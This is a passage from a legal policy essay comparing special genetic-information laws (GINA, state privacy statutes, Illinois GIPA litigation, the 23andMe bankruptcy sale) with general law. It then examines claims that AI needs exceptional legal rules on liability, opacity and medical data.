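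This result can be defended because a laboratory that has a cheek swab can run other tests on it later. Fortune (2015) reported privacy groups' concern that employers might use such samples to learn about medical conditions, and Annas and his colleagues had made the same argument about stored samples twenty years earlier. If the rule covered only health tests, employees would have to trust that nobody ran one on their samples. Critics of special rules could make the weaker argument that the result was an accident of drafting, since Congress was worried about discrimination and these men suffered none.

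### Why there are so few charges

After the Atlas verdict, a spokesperson for the Genetic Alliance, an advocacy group for people with genetic disorders, told the *New York Times* that it was surprising how few other lawsuits there had been. *Fortune* suggested that either people did not know about the law or it was working as intended. A third possibility is that there was never much discrimination to report.

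The evidence from before 2008 favours the third explanation, at least for hiring and firing. Greely had found few well-documented cases, and his reasons for thinking that employers had little incentive to discriminate do not depend on GINA.

Deterrence is more plausible for the collection of family history. Employers used to ask about it routinely on medical forms, and removing a question takes almost no effort. If most employers removed it, the Act prevented many violations that the charge figures cannot measure. But deterrence was clearly incomplete, because a company as large as Dollar General was still asking.

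Low awareness of the law would also keep the numbers down, as would Shavell's problem of injuries that victims never discover. An applicant who answers a question about a parent's diabetes may not realise that the question is illegal, and an applicant rejected because of the answer may never find out. All these explanations are consistent with a low count, so telling them apart would require other evidence, such as research comparing employers' forms and hiring decisions before and after 2009. On present evidence, GINA probably affected employers' questions more than their hiring decisions.

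### Fear of testing

Congress wanted GINA to reassure people as well as protect them. A law can reassure people only if they know about it and it covers what they fear, and GINA has problems with both.

In 2015 Robert Green, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 79% of respondents to a survey were unfamiliar with the Act. After reading a description of it, about 30% said they were more concerned about discrimination than before, presumably because they had not thought about life insurance until they learned that the Act did not cover it. Green's team had also recruited patients for a trial of whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA. About a quarter of those who declined gave fear of discrimination by insurers as a reason.

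The later figures show that fear continued to keep people out of research after the Act, and that much of the remaining fear concerned insurance the Act doesn't regulate. Researchers often have to tell volunteers about this gap when asking for their consent. The figures don't show that GINA failed to reduce fear. The refusal rate of nearly a third that Francis Collins reported in 1998 came from a different kind of study, among women who faced different risks, so the difference between it and the later figures doesn't establish a trend.

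People can also keep fearing genetic discrimination when a law does restrict it. Rensink, Schermer and Bolt (2026), in *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks*, discuss the Netherlands, where the law limits life insurers' access to genetic results. Mortgages there often require life insurance, and many Dutch people at risk of inherited disease still fear that a bad result could keep them from getting a mortgage, even in cases where it would not. Some may avoid testing because of this unfounded fear, and a simpler rule might help them more than a stricter one.

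### The general ban that followed

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 took the approach that Murray's Task Force had recommended in 1993. Since 2014, insurers selling to individuals and small employers have had to accept every applicant. They may vary premiums by age, place, family size and tobacco use, but not by health. Nora and Paul now pay the same if they are the same age, live in the same area and don't smoke. Neither would lose cover or pay more for it after a heart attack.

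For these customers, the general rule made most of GINA's ban on genetic pricing unnecessary. Clayton and colleagues consider the general rule the better design, because a ban on all health-based discrimination protects both people who carry a risk and people who are already ill. Nobody has to decide whether a risk score is genetic, because a judge asks only whether the insurer used one of the few permitted factors.

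Parts of Title I still matter. The 2010 limits on pricing do not apply to insurance sold to large employers, so GINA is still the rule that stops an insurer from charging a large company more because of its workers' genetic results. It also prevents health plans from requesting genetic tests. And it would matter again to individuals if Congress repealed the general ban, as Republicans tried to do in 2017.

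The general rule in the Affordable Care Act was much harder to pass. GINA passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House of Representatives 414 to 1, while that act became law without any Republican votes. According to Clayton and colleagues, gene-specific laws attract more support because they cover less. The broader law also required more government money. If insurers must accept sick people at the standard price, healthy people have a reason to wait until they are ill to buy insurance, which raises premiums for those who remain insured. Congress responded with subsidies and, until 2019, a tax penalty for going without insurance. GINA needed neither, because it left insurers free to charge people more for illnesses they already had.

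The special law therefore gave people at genetic risk some protection several years before others received it. This was a benefit, but people who were already ill, who had the most to gain from protection, had to wait.

### Life, disability and long-term care insurance

No federal law stops a life insurer from asking for a BRCA result and charging more because of it. The same is true of disability insurance, which replaces the income of people who can't work, and long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes or help at home. Some states restrict these insurers.

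Insurers defend their access to test results by pointing to adverse selection, which happens when people who know they are at high risk buy more cover than others do. Suppose a thousand people each pay $200 a year for life insurance, and the premiums are just enough to pay the claims. If twenty people with bad test results then join at the same price, claims rise by more than the extra premiums. The insurer has to charge everyone more, and some healthy customers leave, so the price rises again. Whether this does serious damage depends on how many people know something the insurer doesn't and how much extra cover they buy.

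There is good evidence that some people act on such knowledge. In a study published in 2005, the economist Cathleen Zick and colleagues followed adult children of Alzheimer's patients, some of whom learned in a trial whether they carried a gene variant associated with the disease. Almost 17% of those who learned they had the variant changed their long-term care cover within a year, compared with about 2% of those who learned they did not. The trial was small, but a 2010 study by the economist Emily Oster and colleagues found a similar pattern in Huntington's disease, with carriers up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

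For life insurance, by contrast, an earlier study by Zick's team found that women who tested positive for a BRCA1 variant did not buy more coverage. Participants in the Alzheimer's trial did not significantly change their life insurance either. This makes sense because Alzheimer's disease often requires years of expensive care but may shorten life by less than a cancer in middle age, and life insurance pays only after the buyer dies. The results suggest that a ban on using genetic tests would be riskier for long-term care insurers than for life insurers. But few people had been tested when these studies were done, and Rensink and colleagues are uncertain whether more detailed predictions will create a serious problem.

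Countries have dealt with the conflict in several ways. In 2018 Britain replaced the agreement between government and insurers that Wilkinson described with a similar code. Insurers may not require anyone to take a genetic test. They may ask for the result of a predictive test, one taken by a person without symptoms, only if it is for Huntington's disease and the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life cover. The financial limit is meant to limit adverse selection. It lets ordinary families buy cover without disclosing a result, but stops a carrier from withholding one to buy a policy worth millions. Insurers have accepted some version of this arrangement since 2001, which suggests their losses under it have been tolerable.

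Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 makes it a crime for a business to require a genetic test, or the result of one, as a condition of a contract, whatever the contract's value. Offenders face fines of up to C$1 million and up to five years in prison. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the law in 2020 by five votes to four, after a dispute over whether the federal parliament had the power to pass it. The Act is easier for customers to understand than the British code but, unlike the code, gives insurers no protection against very large policies.

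Under an industry agreement that began in 2019, Australian life insurers were not to ask for genetic results on policies of up to A$500,000, and the industry itself was responsible for compliance. In September 2024 the government announced that it would ban the use of adverse predictive genetic results for policies of any size, and it introduced a bill in November 2025.

Unlike GINA, all three countries' restrictions cover only test results and leave insurers free to ask about family history. A man whose father died of Huntington's disease may have to pay more or go without cover even if he has never taken a test, while a woman with a harmful BRCA variant and no known family history can buy a policy at the standard price. Allowing questions about family history keeps insurers' costs down, because many people with serious inherited risks have relatives who fell ill first. It also repeats the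 unfairness Wilkinson found between Anna and Bertha.

Rensink and colleagues describe two ideas of fairness behind such rules. One is the actuarial fairness that American insurers defended in the 1990s. The other is that people agree to share the costs of those who are less fortunate. Dutch law combines the two by letting insurers ask for genetic results only above a certain amount of cover. The argument for sharing costs is stronger when people need insurance to obtain a home than when they are buying an unusually large policy.

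New tests will make it harder to apply rules that cover only genetic information. A Dutch research consortium is developing a model to predict when a Huntington's carrier will become ill, using the mutation together with brain scans, blood proteins and clinical examinations. An insurer that learned of a predicted onset between 48 and 53 might cautiously base its price on 48, even though the prediction could be wrong. Legislators would have to decide whether that prediction counts as genetic information. They would not have to decide this if a financial limit applied to every prediction about people without symptoms, as Rensink and colleagues' argument would allow.

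## State genetic privacy laws and the sale of 23andMe

GINA sets a national minimum, and states can go further. Many already had their own genetic laws by 2008, and these cover more than discrimination. Some determine who may test a person's DNA, who may see the result and even who owns it.

### What the state laws require

*Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing* (Miller and Tucker, 2015) sorts state genetic privacy laws into three groups. Seventeen states had informed consent laws, which require a person's agreement before anyone tests their DNA or obtains the result. Twenty-seven had redisclosure laws, which require whoever holds a result to get the person's permission before passing it on. If a woman has a BRCA test at a hospital, a consent law applies when the hospital takes her blood, and a redisclosure law applies if it later wants to send her result to a drug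 company. The third group, anti-discrimination laws, limits what insurers and employers may do with genetic information.

Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana define genetic information as the person's property. Miller and Tucker count this as a form of control over redisclosure. Alaska extends the property right to the DNA sample. Washington instead amended its general medical privacy law to include genetic information in the definition of healthcare information.

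More recent statutes regulate companies that sell DNA tests directly to consumers. Clayton and colleagues explain that HIPAA doesn't cover these companies because Congress wrote it mainly as an insurance statute, and its privacy rules apply to insurers and healthcare providers.

Many of the newer state genetic privacy laws follow a model drafted by the Coalition for Genetic Data Protection, whose only two members were 23andMe and its competitor Ancestry, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Questions Arise Over Recently Passed Genetic Privacy Legislation*. The model requires privacy notices in plain language and express consent for many uses of the data. States have adapted it differently. Montana generally requires the authorities to get a warrant for genetic data, while Tennessee and Texas also accept other legal process, such as a subpoena, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's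 *The DNA of Genetic Privacy Legislation*.

### How the laws affected testing

A privacy law can encourage genetic testing by reassuring patients, or discourage it by adding paperwork and reminding them of the risks. Miller and Tucker studied the effect using a federal health survey that asked 81,543 people in 2000, 2005 and 2010 whether they had ever had a genetic test for cancer risk, and 0.54% said they had. They compared changes in testing in states that adopted a law with changes over the same years in states that did not, adjusting for respondents' age, sex, race, insurance and family history of cancer.

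| Type of state law | Respondents living under it | Estimated change in testing (percentage points) | Change relative to the 0.54% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 29% | −0.45 | −83% |
| Control over redisclosure | 52% | +0.37 | +69% |
| Ban on genetic discrimination | 89% | +0.08 (not statistically significant) | +16% |
| General medical privacy law limiting disclosure | 80% | +0.30 | +56% |

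The estimate implies that in a population of 100,000, a consent law reduces the number of people who have had a test from about 540 to about 90. This seems to be partly because fewer hospitals offered testing. In separate data for 2003 to 2010, consent laws reduced the share of hospital systems with a genetic testing service by 1.6 percentage points, about a tenth of the average. Redisclosure laws had no such effect on hospitals, so Miller and Tucker attribute the rise in testing under those laws to patients feeling reassured.

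Such a study could mislead if people in some states became more interested in medical tests at the same time as their legislators passed privacy laws. In that case, rates of HIV testing and flu vaccination should have changed too. The genetic laws had no significant effect on either, which makes this explanation less likely. The effects of consent and redisclosure laws were also larger among people who had heard of genetic testing, as one would expect if the laws caused them.

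The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their direction. Only about 440 people in the whole sample, an average of 0.54%, had taken a test. The benefit of redisclosure laws appears only after the study adjusts for consent laws, which states often passed as well. On these estimates, a state with both would see almost no change. The finding of "no effect" for discrimination bans is also uncertain, because its margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about two-thirds.

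MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, which covered the version later published in *Management Science*, swaps the two percentages, giving an 83% rise under patient control and a 69% fall under notice and consent. Both effects have the same direction as before, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely on the exact figures. Tucker cautioned in the article that the findings concern hospital patients, who receive formal counselling, and may not apply to people who buy a test online.

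A fall in testing can be harmless, since some patients may decline a test they never wanted once someone explains it. But the fall in the number of hospitals offering tests has no such benefit. The study is the best available measurement of the drawbacks of different privacy rules. It suggests that a legislature worried about deterring patients should prioritize regulating what happens to test results over requiring patients to sign another form.

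Miller and Tucker thought that the separate effects of genetic laws gave some support to special legislation, but their figures also support general law. Medical privacy laws covering all health information raised genetic testing almost as much as the genetic redisclosure laws did. They also raised HIV testing by 2.4 percentage points. The genetic laws, which don't protect HIV results, did not raise HIV testing.

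General privacy rules also have drawbacks. In *Frontiers of Health Policy*, Miller and Tucker (2017) summarise earlier research which found that a hospital's adoption of electronic records made neighbouring hospitals more likely to adopt them, but only in states without hospital privacy laws. Hospitals in states with such laws were also twice as likely to buy systems that could not easily exchange records with others.

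### Illinois and the family-history question

How a law is enforced matters as much as what it forbids. GIPA, the Illinois genetic privacy act of 1998, lets "any person aggrieved" sue directly, whereas GINA requires them to file a charge with the EEOC first. GIPA also sets fixed damages, so plaintiffs don't have to prove the dollar value of their injury. These range from $2,500 to $15,000 depending on whether the violation was negligent, reckless or intentional, and the defendant may also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* (2026).

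These sums add up quickly in a class action. If they had applied to the 498 applicants in the Dollar General case, the company would have faced about $1.2 million to $7.5 million for the family-history questions alone. It paid $1 million to settle the whole case.

Illinois employers attracted little attention under the Act for most of its first 25 years. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories* (2024) counted at least 30 proposed class actions that plaintiffs filed in federal court, or employers moved there, between 2023 and October 2024. Many concerned medical examinations for new workers, and the defendants included AbbVie, United Airlines and Union Pacific. The suits continued in 2025, when a former equipment operator sued the city of Evanston.

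Few of these employers had tested anyone's DNA. The Act covers them because, as Inside Privacy's *Employers Beware New Wave of Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act Litigation* points out, it uses HIPAA's definition of genetic information, which includes diseases in a person's family. The Act also requires employers to treat genetic information consistently with GINA. An employer that asks the old and routine question "Has anyone in your family had heart disease?" is therefore requesting genetic information.

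Early rulings favoured the plaintiffs. National Law Review's *Getting Too Personal* reports that in *McKnight v. United Airlines* (2024), a federal judge held that people have five years to sue and that those living outside Illinois may sue if the events took place mainly in the state. A longer period means more applicants in each class. But the Act doesn't cover every medical question. In April 2024 a state court dismissed a claim against a hospital that had allegedly asked a worker about her own health but not her family's.

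The plaintiffs argue that the statute is working as written. *Illinois GIPA Lawsuits*, a guide for potential claimants on ClassAction.org, explains that a question about relatives' cancer or diabetes can violate the Act because the answer may contain genetic information. On this view, it doesn't matter that the question is routine or that the employer never uses the answer. Legislators chose to forbid the question, and they set fixed damages because an applicant can rarely prove what an employer did with the information. This argument is strong, and it also addresses Shavell's problem of injurers who escape suit.

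In March 2026, Judge Manish Shah accepted much of this argument but still ruled against the worker in *Henry v. AbbVie, Inc* (2026). Daniel Henry started as a contract technician at an AbbVie plant, where another company, Premise Health, examined him. He said that a nurse asked about cancer, hepatitis and heart problems in his family, which the nurse denied. Shah assumed for the ruling that Henry's account was true.

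AbbVie argued that it had never told the nurses to ask about family history. Shah replied that this was not enough, because doctors and nurses commonly ask about it, so an employer must tell them not to. AbbVie also relied on its questionnaire, which told workers not to provide genetic information. Shah accepted this as a defence for anything Henry might have written on the form, but not automatically for his answers to a nurse's spoken questions, since he might not have realised that the instruction applied to those too.

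AbbVie won on a different point, the Act's ban on asking for genetic information "as a condition of employment" or of a job application. Henry had left the relevant section of the form blank and kept his job, and AbbVie did not learn of the spoken questions until he sued. A former AbbVie training coordinator testified that he had to complete the examination, but Shah found that workers could do so without answering every question.

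This distinction could defeat many similar suits if other judges adopt it. The Evanston plaintiff, for example, says he could not start work until he had finished his medical exam. That may not be enough unless he also had to answer the questions about his family. *Henry* is a trial court decision, however, so other judges do not have to follow it.

The Illinois experience shows both the strength and the main drawback of fixed damages. An employer can comply at little cost by instructing the clinic and putting a warning on the form, and the threat of a class action gives it a good reason to do both. But the potential payments bear little relation to the harm. A thousand applicants who answered one question and all got the job could still claim between $2.5 million and $15 million in total. A legislature could keep the right to sue and reduce this problem by setting lower damages where the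 employer never received or used the answer.

### 23andMe before the bankruptcy

23andMe, founded in California, sold kits that let customers mail in a saliva sample and learn about their ancestry and their risk of certain diseases. Its first major legal problem came from general law, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it a warning letter in November 2013 directing it to stop marketing its health-related tests directly to consumers.

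The FDA acted under its authority over medical devices, which covers products intended to diagnose disease, from thermometers to DNA tests, so it didn't need a genetic statute. A false BRCA result could lead a healthy woman to have unnecessary surgery, and the ordinary requirement to show that a diagnostic product works already addressed that danger. 23andMe later returned to the market with health reports that the agency had authorised. But device law didn't determine what the company could do with its growing collection of DNA data.

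In 2023 hackers got into about 14,000 customer accounts at 23andMe and used them to reach information about nearly 7 million people (Fortune, 2026). The breach led to lawsuits, and the company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. It also blamed inflation and competition, but the judge thought the legal claims over the breach were perhaps the biggest strain on its finances.

### The sale of the data

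The company's most valuable asset was its data on about 13 million customers, more than 80% of whom had agreed to take part in medical research. Seven bidders joined the May 2025 auction, which opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a new non-profit funded by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki and her affiliates, then offered $305 million, and Regeneron did not bid again.

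More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mainly on privacy grounds. Many later dropped their objections. Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025) reports that 17 states and the District told the court that TTAM was not really a third party, because Wojcicki had founded and run 23andMe. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to object. Insurance Journal reported that California's lawyer said in court, "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party."

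Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June 2025 in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. He first had to decide whether state genetic laws applied in bankruptcy. Since 2005, federal bankruptcy law has restricted the sale of personal information where a company's privacy policy forbids it. The sale must either fit the policy or win the court's approval after an independent ombudsman has examined it. 23andMe had warned customers in its policy since 2007 that a buyer of the business might acquire their information. The company and TTAM argued that federal law therefore preempted, or displaced, state restrictions on a sale consistent with that policy.

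Walsh rejected the argument. He noted that bankrupt companies must obey laws against selling human organs or endangered species, and that nothing suggested Congress had wanted to let them ignore privacy laws. His ruling means that state genetic statutes can restrict a bankruptcy sale.

The five states' laws generally require a testing company to get a customer's separate express consent before it transfers or discloses genetic data to another "person" or, in California, a "third party". If the laws applied to the sale, 23andMe would have had to ask every customer in those states for consent, and many would never have answered.

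The company had planned the sale in two steps to avoid this. It would first move its business and data to a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh agreed that the first step was a transfer, but not one to another person in the sense the statutes intended. He reasoned that the laws, read literally, would require a company to get every customer's consent before hiring an employee who needed access to the data or reorganising to improve security. The second step was a sale of shares in the subsidiary, which moved no data, and none of the statutes regulated a change of ownership.

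The states replied that the result was the same as a direct sale, since a new owner ended up with the DNA. They had a point, and Walsh acknowledged that their argument was not "preposterous". But TTAM could have completed the deal in a third way, by taking over the existing company through a reorganisation plan and leaving the data where it was. That would not have required consent either, would have cost perhaps $20 million more and would not have included the new privacy promises. A stricter reading of the consent laws would therefore probably have delayed the sale without giving customers more control.

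Texas also pointed to the "exclusive" property right that its statute gives people in their samples and test results. Walsh answered that 23andMe was selling only what it owned, so any property right a Texan customer had would survive the sale. In his view, customers exercise control by acting, such as by deleting an account, and a company does not have to seek permission from those who stay silent. The property right therefore gave Texans little protection beyond the rights to refuse a test, opt out and delete their data.

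The ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, had recommended asking every customer for consent even if no law required it. He also wanted the buyer to accept a duty of loyalty, meaning a promise not to use the data against customers' interests. Walsh declined to impose either condition. Requiring consent might have ended the deal or pushed the parties towards the reorganisation plan, and he had no way to set up a system for enforcing a duty of loyalty. He suggested that Richards take the loyalty proposal to Congress and the state legislatures.

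TTAM did accept other conditions. It kept 23andMe's privacy policy and promised to let customers delete their data or leave the research programme at any time. It agreed not to share personal information with insurance companies, to limit future sales of the business and to obey privacy laws that might otherwise exempt it as a non-profit. Customers also received two years of identity-theft monitoring. About 1.9 million people, roughly one customer in eight, had already deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy.

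California asked the courts to pause the sale while it appealed. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reports that a district judge refused, doubting that the state had shown harm to its people or a violation of its genetic privacy law. The federal appeals court also refused to intervene, and the sale closed in July. California dropped its appeal in August (Bloomberg Law, 2025), so no appeals court decided whether Walsh had read the statutes correctly.

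### What each law contributed

Bankruptcy law provided the public hearing, the notices to customers and the ombudsman, all of which would also apply to a bankrupt bookshop with sensitive customer records. The genetic statutes provided the states' main legal objection to the sale, which gave them some bargaining power. Missouri's Attorney General (2025), in *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe*, credited the states' efforts for the conditions on the sale. That is plausible, since TTAM had good reason to reduce opposition, but Wojcicki may have wanted to make some of the promises anyway.

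In an earlier bankruptcy, in 2024, the genetic testing company Invitae sold its assets, including genetic data. State genetic privacy laws existed then too, but nobody objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman. This suggests that the laws helped in 23andMe's case largely because the company was famous and attorneys general chose to act.

The states' claims over the breach, by contrast, alleged unreasonable security practices, which a state could allege against any company that failed to protect personal information. More than 40 states shared $18 million to settle those claims, according to Law360's *States Will Get $18M From 23andMe Ch. 11 For Data Breach*. A week earlier, the bankruptcy court had approved a $46.75 million settlement with breach claimants. If all of the nearly 7 million people affected had claimed an equal share, each would have received less than $7.

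California sued separately in May 2026 under its consumer and privacy laws, alleging that the company had misled customers and failed to take obvious precautions. The breach affected 855,541 Californians, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026). Six weeks later, Walsh ruled that the bankruptcy plan prevented the state from seeking money from Chrome, though it could still seek other remedies (Stempel, *California cannot seek damages from 23andMe successor over 2023 data breach*, 2026). Bankruptcy can therefore weaken liability under both general and special law, much as one would expect from Shavell's point about judgment-proof companies.

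### The new bills

In 2025 the bankruptcy prompted US senators to introduce the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would require customers' consent before a bankrupt company could sell their genetic information. The bill would address the states' main complaint about 23andMe, but it would not restrict who could buy a solvent testing company.

Utah and South Dakota also enacted genetic privacy laws in 2026, according to Canter's *Utah and South Dakota Enact Genetic Privacy Laws* (2026). Canter also describes a bill that would make it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to wilfully sell or transfer genetic data without express consent. The existing statute provides only for civil penalties of up to $10,000.

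Heavier penalties would deter a company from secretly selling its database. They would not by themselves have changed the result in 23andMe's case, because Walsh found no transfer that required consent, and the bill still depends on a sale or transfer. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to regulate changes of ownership directly. It could require the company to notify customers and give them time to delete their data before a new owner takes control. This would be much easier than obtaining consent from millions of people, many of whom no longer read the company's emails. The rule need not be limited to DNA, since customers of a failing therapy app have just as much reason to care who buys their records.

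## What is said to make AI different

The disputes over genetic information were about who could collect it, read it, sell it and base decisions on it. The claims about AI are broader. Scholars and lawmakers name at least seven features that they say general law cannot handle: AI systems are opaque, act in ways nobody planned, serve almost any purpose, change quickly, pass through many companies, repeat their errors on a large scale and might cause a catastrophe.

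Shevchenko and Zhavoronkov, two philosophers, observe that people apply exceptionalism to things that are not yet entirely familiar, so some items may drop off the list as AI becomes more familiar. As with Lessig's shopkeeper, each feature matters only if an existing rule depends on its absence.

### Opacity and change

Someone who sues for negligence must show what the defendant did wrong and that it caused the injury, while someone who alleges a defective design must usually point to a better design. Both are hard to do when nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did. *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson's defence of general law, gives the example of an automated truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because it has mistaken the stopped cars for background scenery. The error lies in the numbers the system learned during training, so there is no faulty line of code to show a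 jury.

Courts have dealt with hidden causes before. In an 1863 English case, a pedestrian was hit by a barrel that fell from a flour dealer's window, and he could not say why it fell. The case is the classic example of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets courts presume carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. Patients injured while unconscious also rely on this doctrine. In 2013 a US federal court let claims over the sudden acceleration of Toyota cars proceed, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug.

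The doctrine works only if people know what ordinarily happens. Most of us are confident that barrels stay put unless someone is careless. We have no comparable experience with driving software that swerves around an obstacle that isn't there, which even a carefully built system might occasionally do. This problem should shrink as accident records accumulate.

Drugs are another parallel to AI, because regulators approve medicines that work in trials even if nobody fully understands how. But a drug's formula and dose stay fixed unless the manufacturer changes them, which often requires a new approval. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, explain that some medical AI systems keep learning from new data. Most medical AI systems that the FDA had approved by then were "locked", meaning that the same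 input always produced the same output. A locked system is easier to assess but not necessarily safer, because it can become outdated as medical knowledge advances. A hospital that doesn't pay for updates could eventually commit malpractice by using a system that was sound when first installed.

Product liability is a poor fit for AI tools that their makers can update after sale, because it depends on whether a product was defective when the company sold it. A legislature could address this without mentioning AI by extending the maker's duty beyond the sale for any product that the maker can update.

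### Acts that nobody intended

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, who have rights and duties, from objects, which have neither. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has addressed the question. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible subject, such as its manufacturer or owner. If they find none, they treat the event as an act of God. This approach works best when the subject controls the object and can predict what it will do. Some scholars believe that AI has already created a "responsibility gap" between the people the law holds responsible and those who ought to be.

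Owned animals also act unpredictably, and strict liability can make an owner pay for a bite that nobody intended. Strict liability could compensate victims of AI too. But a dog can do only a few kinds of damage, in one place at a time, so its owner and an insurer know roughly what to expect. Employees are more like AI in the range of work they do. An employer generally pays for wrongs that employees commit on the job, but an AI system has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit a wrong in this sense. Courts also attribute intentions to corporations, but they base them on what directors and staff knew, and when an AI agent does something harmful, there may be nobody who had the relevant knowledge.

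The difficulty of attributing intent to AI matters more for some legal rules than for others. Dickinson, following the law professor Eugene Volokh, points out that defamation requires only publication and fault, usually at least negligence, so the speaker need not mean what is said. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a libel claim over a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for designing a chatbot carelessly, or for leaving a false statement in place after learning of it. Common-law fraud is harder to apply because the plaintiff must prove an intention to deceive. Consumer protection statutes have already dropped that requirement, so they can cover a misleading chatbot even if no one meant it to mislead.

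Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, has proposed a negligence standard that doesn't require looking inside the system. An AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose people drive 90% of all miles and injure two people per million miles, while AI systems drive the other 10% and injure one per million. If the average is weighted by miles driven, it is 1.9, and a system that injures 1.5 people per million miles counts as reasonable. Once AI systems drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.1 and the same system no longer meets the standard.

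The standard would tighten as the technology improved, which is attractive. However, a pedestrian hit by a system that met it would get no compensation, even if any human driver would have seen her.

### Many uses and many hands

Defendants are usually liable only for harms they could have foreseen. According to Wang and Barocas, the developer of a predictive tool knows its purpose and often builds it with the customer, whereas strangers will adapt a general model for uses its developer never considered. Courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone, but a chatbot, unlike a telephone, composes its own words. Model developers can also keep control over their systems after release. And although a developer cannot foresee each conversation, it can foresee that some users will ask for medical advice.

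One company may train a model, another fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job) and a third build it into an app. Product liability law deals with long supply chains by making every seller in the chain liable to the victim and leaving the sellers to sort out among themselves who ultimately pays.

Component makers get more protection. A brake supplier is generally liable only if the brakes were defective, fitting them made them defective, or it took a substantial part in fitting them to the car. Brakes remain recognisable after assembly, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so an expert may be unable to separate the original developer's contribution from that of the company that adapted it. Wang and Barocas reasonably expect this to produce costly litigation, but if every company in the chain is liable to the victim, the dispute is mostly about how they divide the damages.

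### Scale and catastrophe

A faulty program can affect patients everywhere, not just those of one careless doctor. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues give the example of billing records. If doctors have habitually entered the highest-paying codes, a system trained on their records will treat expensive procedures as normal and recommend them. Defective drugs also injure many people, and courts have experience with the mass litigation that follows. But those patients have an injury to sue over, while patients who get a slightly worse recommendation may not notice any harm. Such harms escape liability for the reasons Shavell gave.

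Lawsuits are an inadequate remedy for a catastrophe because the defendant could not pay for the damage. The usual comparison is with nuclear power, for which governments restrict access to materials and set safety procedures in advance. Wang and Barocas generally oppose rules based on technical features, but would allow them if rules about uses are impractical, the benefits exceed the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.

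The nuclear parallel is weakest on enforcement, because inspectors can guard nuclear fuel, a scarce physical material, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. There is also little or no historical record from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Barbara Evans and the warning from genetics

Evans (2023), who teaches law and engineering at the University of Florida, applied the experience of genetics to AI in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*. She calls genetic exceptionalism an error and recalls that scholars once feared the genome held "toxic knowledge". The case for treating genetic information specially weakened as scientists learned what genetic tests could and could not do. She admits that medical AI may be the latest new thing for "scholars hoping for something exceptional to write about". Anyone who wants special rules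 should state precisely what justifies them.

Evans criticized the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022 as a single set of principles for AI in every setting. One principle was that developers should ask people's permission before using their data. Evans tested this principle on software that compares a patient with many earlier patients and suggests a diagnosis or treatment to the doctor. She found several reasons why consent was the wrong rule.

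- Patients who are ill and in pain will agree to almost anything, so consent protects them poorly. Medical law relies instead on the duties of doctors and hospitals to keep information confidential. The federal privacy rule under HIPAA lists 27 ways to reuse or share health information, and 22 need no consent.
- Treating the sick and tracking epidemics can justify uses of data that advertising cannot. Societies usually make such decisions about public safety collectively, as they do with traffic lights.
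- People who agree to share their records differ medically from those who refuse, and probably demographically too. Software that learns only from volunteers may therefore give bad advice to everyone else. Many existing tools already work best for white men.
- Clinical records must meet standards of accuracy, and patients have a right to see the conclusions that doctors draw about them. Neither is generally true when a shop infers from purchases of unscented soap and cotton balls that a customer is pregnant.

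Evans would therefore make the rules depend on the intended use of information, not its content. The inference that a woman is pregnant would fall under medical privacy law in a clinic and perhaps under a stricter consent rule in a shop. The FDA already uses intended use to decide which products it regulates.

Most of these reasons are about medicine and would apply without any AI. The exception is selection bias, which becomes more dangerous when software learns from the data and then advises people missing from it. This is her strongest argument because she identifies a mechanism, though she accepts that consent is only one of many causes. For example, people who cannot get medical care leave no records, whatever the consent rule. Miller and Tucker's earlier finding that consent laws reduced genetic testing partly supports her concern, since fewer tests mean less data.

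Evans mainly defends existing medical law against a new set of rules for all AI. But she finds a gap in it, because the software companies that now receive patients' data do not owe the duties that doctors owe. Extending those duties to them would amend general law. Cohen (2025), a health law scholar at Harvard, sees a wider gap. He writes that health AI tools fall between the agencies' jurisdictions and are often "unreachable" by laws on medical products, privacy, research and quality of care.

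### The definition problem

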